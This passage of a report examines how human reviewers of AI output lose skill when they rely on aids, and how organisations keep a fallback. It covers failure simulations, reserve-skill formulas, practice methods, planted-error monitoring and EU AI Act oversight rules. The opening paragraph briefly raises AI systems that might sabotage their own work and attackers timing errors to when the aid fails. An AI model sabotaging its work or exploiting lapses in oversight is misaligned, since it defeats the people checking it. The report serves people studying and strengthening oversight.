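In the simulation, the strongest aid is still the best choice on average. Including periods when the aid fails, the organisation misses 8.8% of errors with the strongest aid and 15.0% with the weakest. During failures alone, it misses 41.3% with the strongest and 23.0% with the weakest. The average is a poor guide if errors become more common when the aid fails, as they might if one software change both disables the aid and introduces faults. It is a worse guide if an attacker chooses the timing. Gan and Gan note that an attacker would strike at the start of a failure that follows a long period of normal work, when the organisation with the strongest aid misses 78.5% of errors. This matters to people who audit AI systems that might sabotage their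 own work, although the simulation doesn't include such a system.

An organisation can instead set a minimum, such as catching half of all errors even when the aid is down. In the simulation, this adds about 15% to the organisation's costs with the strongest aid. It adds nothing with the two weaker aids, because reviewers already keep enough skill to meet the minimum. Organisations that don't bear all the harm from their errors have less reason to keep reviewers in practice. With the middle aid, an organisation that bears only 30% of the harm catches 23% of errors when the aid fails, compared with 50% for one that bears it all.

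The argument holds only if people and the aid can replace each other. Some tools produce output that only an expert can interpret, and improving such a tool may make expertise more valuable. A team can test for this by measuring whether the aid raises d′ squared by more for skilled reviewers than for weaker ones.

### How much skill to keep in reserve

Retraining people after the aid fails doesn't protect the decisions they make before the training takes effect. Suppose that reviewers need a skill of 1 to meet the minimum, lose 10% of their skill each period, and get no benefit from new training until four periods after the failure. If they start at 1, they fall to 0.90, 0.81 and then 0.729. To stay at 1 or above until the training helps, they have to start higher:

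starting skill = required skill ÷ (share kept each period)^(periods until training helps − 1) = 1 ÷ 0.9³ = 1.372

Skill here is measured on the d′-squared scale, so the extra amount is a different size when expressed as a catch rate. Reviewers like those in the first table would have to catch about 60% of errors at the start to still catch 50% in the fourth period, and about 96% at the start to still catch 90%.

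The reserve can be smaller if training that began earlier is still adding to reviewers' skill. If it adds 0.1 each period, reviewers who start at 1 will stay at 1. They may also recover some skill by working without the aid.

When the aid fails, reviewers can respond immediately by objecting more readily. In the simulation, the organisation with the strongest aid then catches 21.5% of errors at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and 50.6% at a rate of 20%. On 980 sound drafts, the higher rate would mean about 196 wrongful rejections instead of 49.

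The 10% loss is only an example, and an organisation would have to measure its own. Research that Gan and Gan cite found that people lose mental skills and skills that demand accuracy faster than physical ones, so reviewers who check text may lose their skill sooner than people who do physical work.

### Ways to practise

*AI as Teammate* describes deskilling as the easiest harm of its kind to remedy in principle, because an organisation can restore the practice that AI displaced. It also calls deskilling the most visible, because people who once scored as competent will score lower. But the decline is visible only if someone keeps testing people without AI. The accounting firm described earlier didn't notice the loss of skill until its software was gone.

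The most realistic practice is ordinary work with the aid switched off, but customers pay for the errors. Suppose that 2% of drafts are faulty, and that reviewers catch 50% of errors alone and 91.1% with the aid, as in Gan and Gan's example. A review takes two minutes alone and one minute with the aid, and comparing a verdict with the aid's or with a known answer takes another half-minute. A team that wants its reviewers to meet 80 faulty drafts without help has these options:

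| Practice | Drafts needed | Extra time | Extra faulty replies sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real drafts without the aid | 4,000 | 67 hours | 33 |
| Real drafts, judged alone and then with the aid | 4,000 | 100 hours | Close to 0 |
| Prepared cases, half of them faulty | 160 | 7 hours, plus preparation | 0 |

Prepared cases let reviewers practise on faults with far less work than other methods, especially if every reviewer uses the same set. They also come with answers, so reviewers find out what they missed, which they seldom do in ordinary work. But the benefit may not fully carry over to ordinary work, where faults are rarer and more varied. Reviewers would get the ordinary mix of cases if they judged some real drafts alone before seeing the aid's output. This approach prevents nearly all the extra errors only if reviewers are willing to change their minds when the aid is right.

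In medicine, practising without AI on real cases can harm patients. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports that AI helped doctors find more growths and miss fewer in several randomised trials. Pedersen and colleagues note that studies of everyday use have been less encouraging, so a day without AI may do less harm than the trials suggest. *Managing the Human Fallback* models the same trade-off for a firm whose workers are less accurate than its AI. Keeping them involved lowers the firm's output now but builds the skill it will need if the AI fails.

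Rotation alternates reviewers between aided and unaided work, which also gives them a break from approving drafts all day, but it too means more missed errors on the unaided shifts. It may not be enough by itself. The Polish endoscopists already had days with and without AI, and their detection rate on the days without it still fell, though the cause is uncertain.

### Evidence on what works

Nobody appears to have compared these methods on people who review model outputs, so the evidence comes from other work. Simulation has some of the best support. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 analysis in which medical trainees who practised deliberately on simulators did better at specific skills than those with traditional clinical training. But the analysis concerned learning a skill, and keeping one may take a different kind of practice. Each task also needs a check that the exercises cover the range of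 cases people meet in routine work.

In a 2016 study of 126 randomly chosen airline pilots, the amount they had flown recently was a better predictor of how well they flew an approach by hand than their total experience was. The pilots weren't assigned to fly more or less, so recent practice may not explain all of the difference in how well they flew.

Changing how the aid works may protect reviewers' skill without separate practice sessions. Trattner describes a high-school mathematics experiment by Bastani and colleagues. Students given unrestricted AI did worse on a later test without AI than students who had never had it. A version designed to guide students through problems avoided most of this harm.

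*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports a similar result with feedback that prompted people to think about how they were using an AI assistant. People who received the feedback relied on the assistant for fewer answers, and on a later test without AI they scored close to, but no better than, people who had never used it. The feedback seems to have prevented a loss of skill rather than improved it.

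In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles with a simulated assistant. When help was easier to get, they asked for it more often, and those who asked did worse after the assistant was removed. Their later skill depended more on how much of the reasoning they did themselves than on how often they asked. For refund agents, this suggests having the agent work out the refund amount, even if the model writes everything else. All three of the paper's experiments studied people learning a task, so they provide little evidence about how experienced reviewers keep a skill they already have.

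AI doesn't always weaken people's unaided skill. Trattner also cites a study by Karny and colleagues in which AI help improved people's decisions while they had it and caused no detectable loss afterwards. An organisation should test for a decline before paying for an expensive programme to reverse one.

### Minimum practice for reactor operators and pilots

The law requires recent practice in some industries. The eCFR's *Conditions of licenses*, part of the US federal regulations, requires nuclear power plant operators to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the role each quarter, about 11% of a full-time job. Those who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, before they can resume. According to Gan and Gan, operators also take an operating test every year and practise specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary.

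The rule for US airline pilots is lighter. To serve on a type of aircraft, they must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in it in the past 90 days.

A rule about practice is useful only if someone records how often people practice. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because relying on automation doesn't reinforce that skill. Three years later a government auditor found that the agency could not determine how often pilots were flying by hand.

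Gan and Gan suggest adapting the reactor rules for reviewers: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test, and supervised work for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would base the minimum on the catch rate the organisation needs rather than on hours. An agent who approves 200 simple replies without the aid has done plenty of unaided checking but may have worked out very few difficult refunds.

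### Mitchell and colleagues' proposals

Mitchell and colleagues put more weight on how an organisation arranges work. They recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI, rotate between aided and unaided work, take enforced breaks and share long or high-stakes jobs across shifts. Reviewers also shouldn't benefit from an output's approval or have targets that reward approving more. A support agent whose bonus depends on replies per hour has a reason to skip the calculation, even if they are well trained.

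Another proposal is to plant known errors in an AI's output and respond to misses with a break, a change of task or retraining. A single miss isn't enough to act on, because a reviewer who usually catches 70% of planted errors will still miss 30% of them. The same reviewer will miss three given errors in a row only about 3% of the time.

Ordinary records can also contain warning signs. Reviews may get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or a reviewer may stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. If a reviewer disagrees with the AI less often, the reviewer may be getting complacent or the AI may have improved. Planted errors can help distinguish the two.

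Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge people's performance. Reviewers might then work to improve the numbers. For example, someone who knows that short reviews look bad can leave a draft open while doing something else.

The proposals draw on research about separate parts of the problem. Some are new and untested, and no one has tried them together. Mitchell and colleagues argue that breaks, rotation and planted errors, unlike training people to be careful, still work when a reviewer's judgement has already weakened.

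They also respond to the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent asks permission to act in the middle of a long plan, and that AI is changing too fast for people to catch up. The first point explains why reviewing an agent is harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to do it. Their evidence is mostly people's own accounts of losing focus, along with an early study of brain activity during essay writing, and neither follows reviewers long enough to show whether they adapt.

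### When a skill isn't worth keeping

Keeping every skill that a machine has taken over would be wasteful. Gan and Gan accept that an organisation may need little or no human reserve if it has another way to stop errors in time, such as a second checker, a safe way to delay the decision, or access to outside experts. A hospital can't postpone emergency treatment, but a refund reply can usually wait until tomorrow, so a company might do better to hold refunds while the aid is down than to keep 200 agents in practice for that day.

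A second checker can greatly reduce the skill that reviewers need. Working alone, the reviewers in the first table would need a d′ squared of 8.56 to catch 90% of errors at 5% false alarms. If they had a backup as good as the first aid, which scores 6.25, and its mistakes were independent of theirs, they would need only 2.31. That is the skill of someone who catches 45% of errors alone at the same false-alarm rate.

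Giving up one skill can also free people to use another. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) considers the worry that people might lose the ability to do a narrow task if a machine always does it for them. It finds no sure way to prevent this, partly because the systems that free up the most judgement for difficult decisions are often the ones people should use first. An agent who no longer calculates refunds might spend the time on guests with unusual problems.

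The case for letting reviewers lose a skill is strongest when they would need it only as a fallback in an emergency that everyone would recognise. Pausing the work doesn't help when the aid fails silently, because nobody knows to pause. Someone also has to judge whether the aid is fit to use again, and the people who provide the adjudicated labels for that test need the same skill. They also supply the independent labels that keep a model from learning its own mistakes. For many organisations, a sensible compromise may be to keep a small group in regular practice and let the other reviewers depend on the aid, with a plan to stop or slow the work if it fails.

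### What EU law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act is one of the few laws that address the people who oversee AI. Its rules on human oversight apply to "high-risk" systems, including those used for decisions such as hiring and AI in some regulated products such as medical devices. A model that drafts refund messages probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a high-risk system must be designed so that the people who oversee it are able to understand what it can and can't do, watch for malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, stop the system safely, and "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely on the system too much. For systems that identify people from their biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts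 on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to give them the support they need, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The organisations must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months in most cases, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk.

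Neither article applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both in July 2026. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems classed as high-risk because of their use, and from August 2, 2028 to those classed as high-risk because they are part of a regulated product. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless.

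The technical standards that would help companies comply are also late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only the quality management standard as published and the rest as still in development.

Knowing about automation bias may not reduce it much, since training and instructions haven't prevented it in experiments. Gan and Gan also point out that the Act doesn't explain how overseers are to stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how anyone would verify that they could do the work without it. A company could meet the wording of Article 26 by training its reviewers once, before it introduces the system. To show that they were still competent two years later, it would need to test them with the system switched off.
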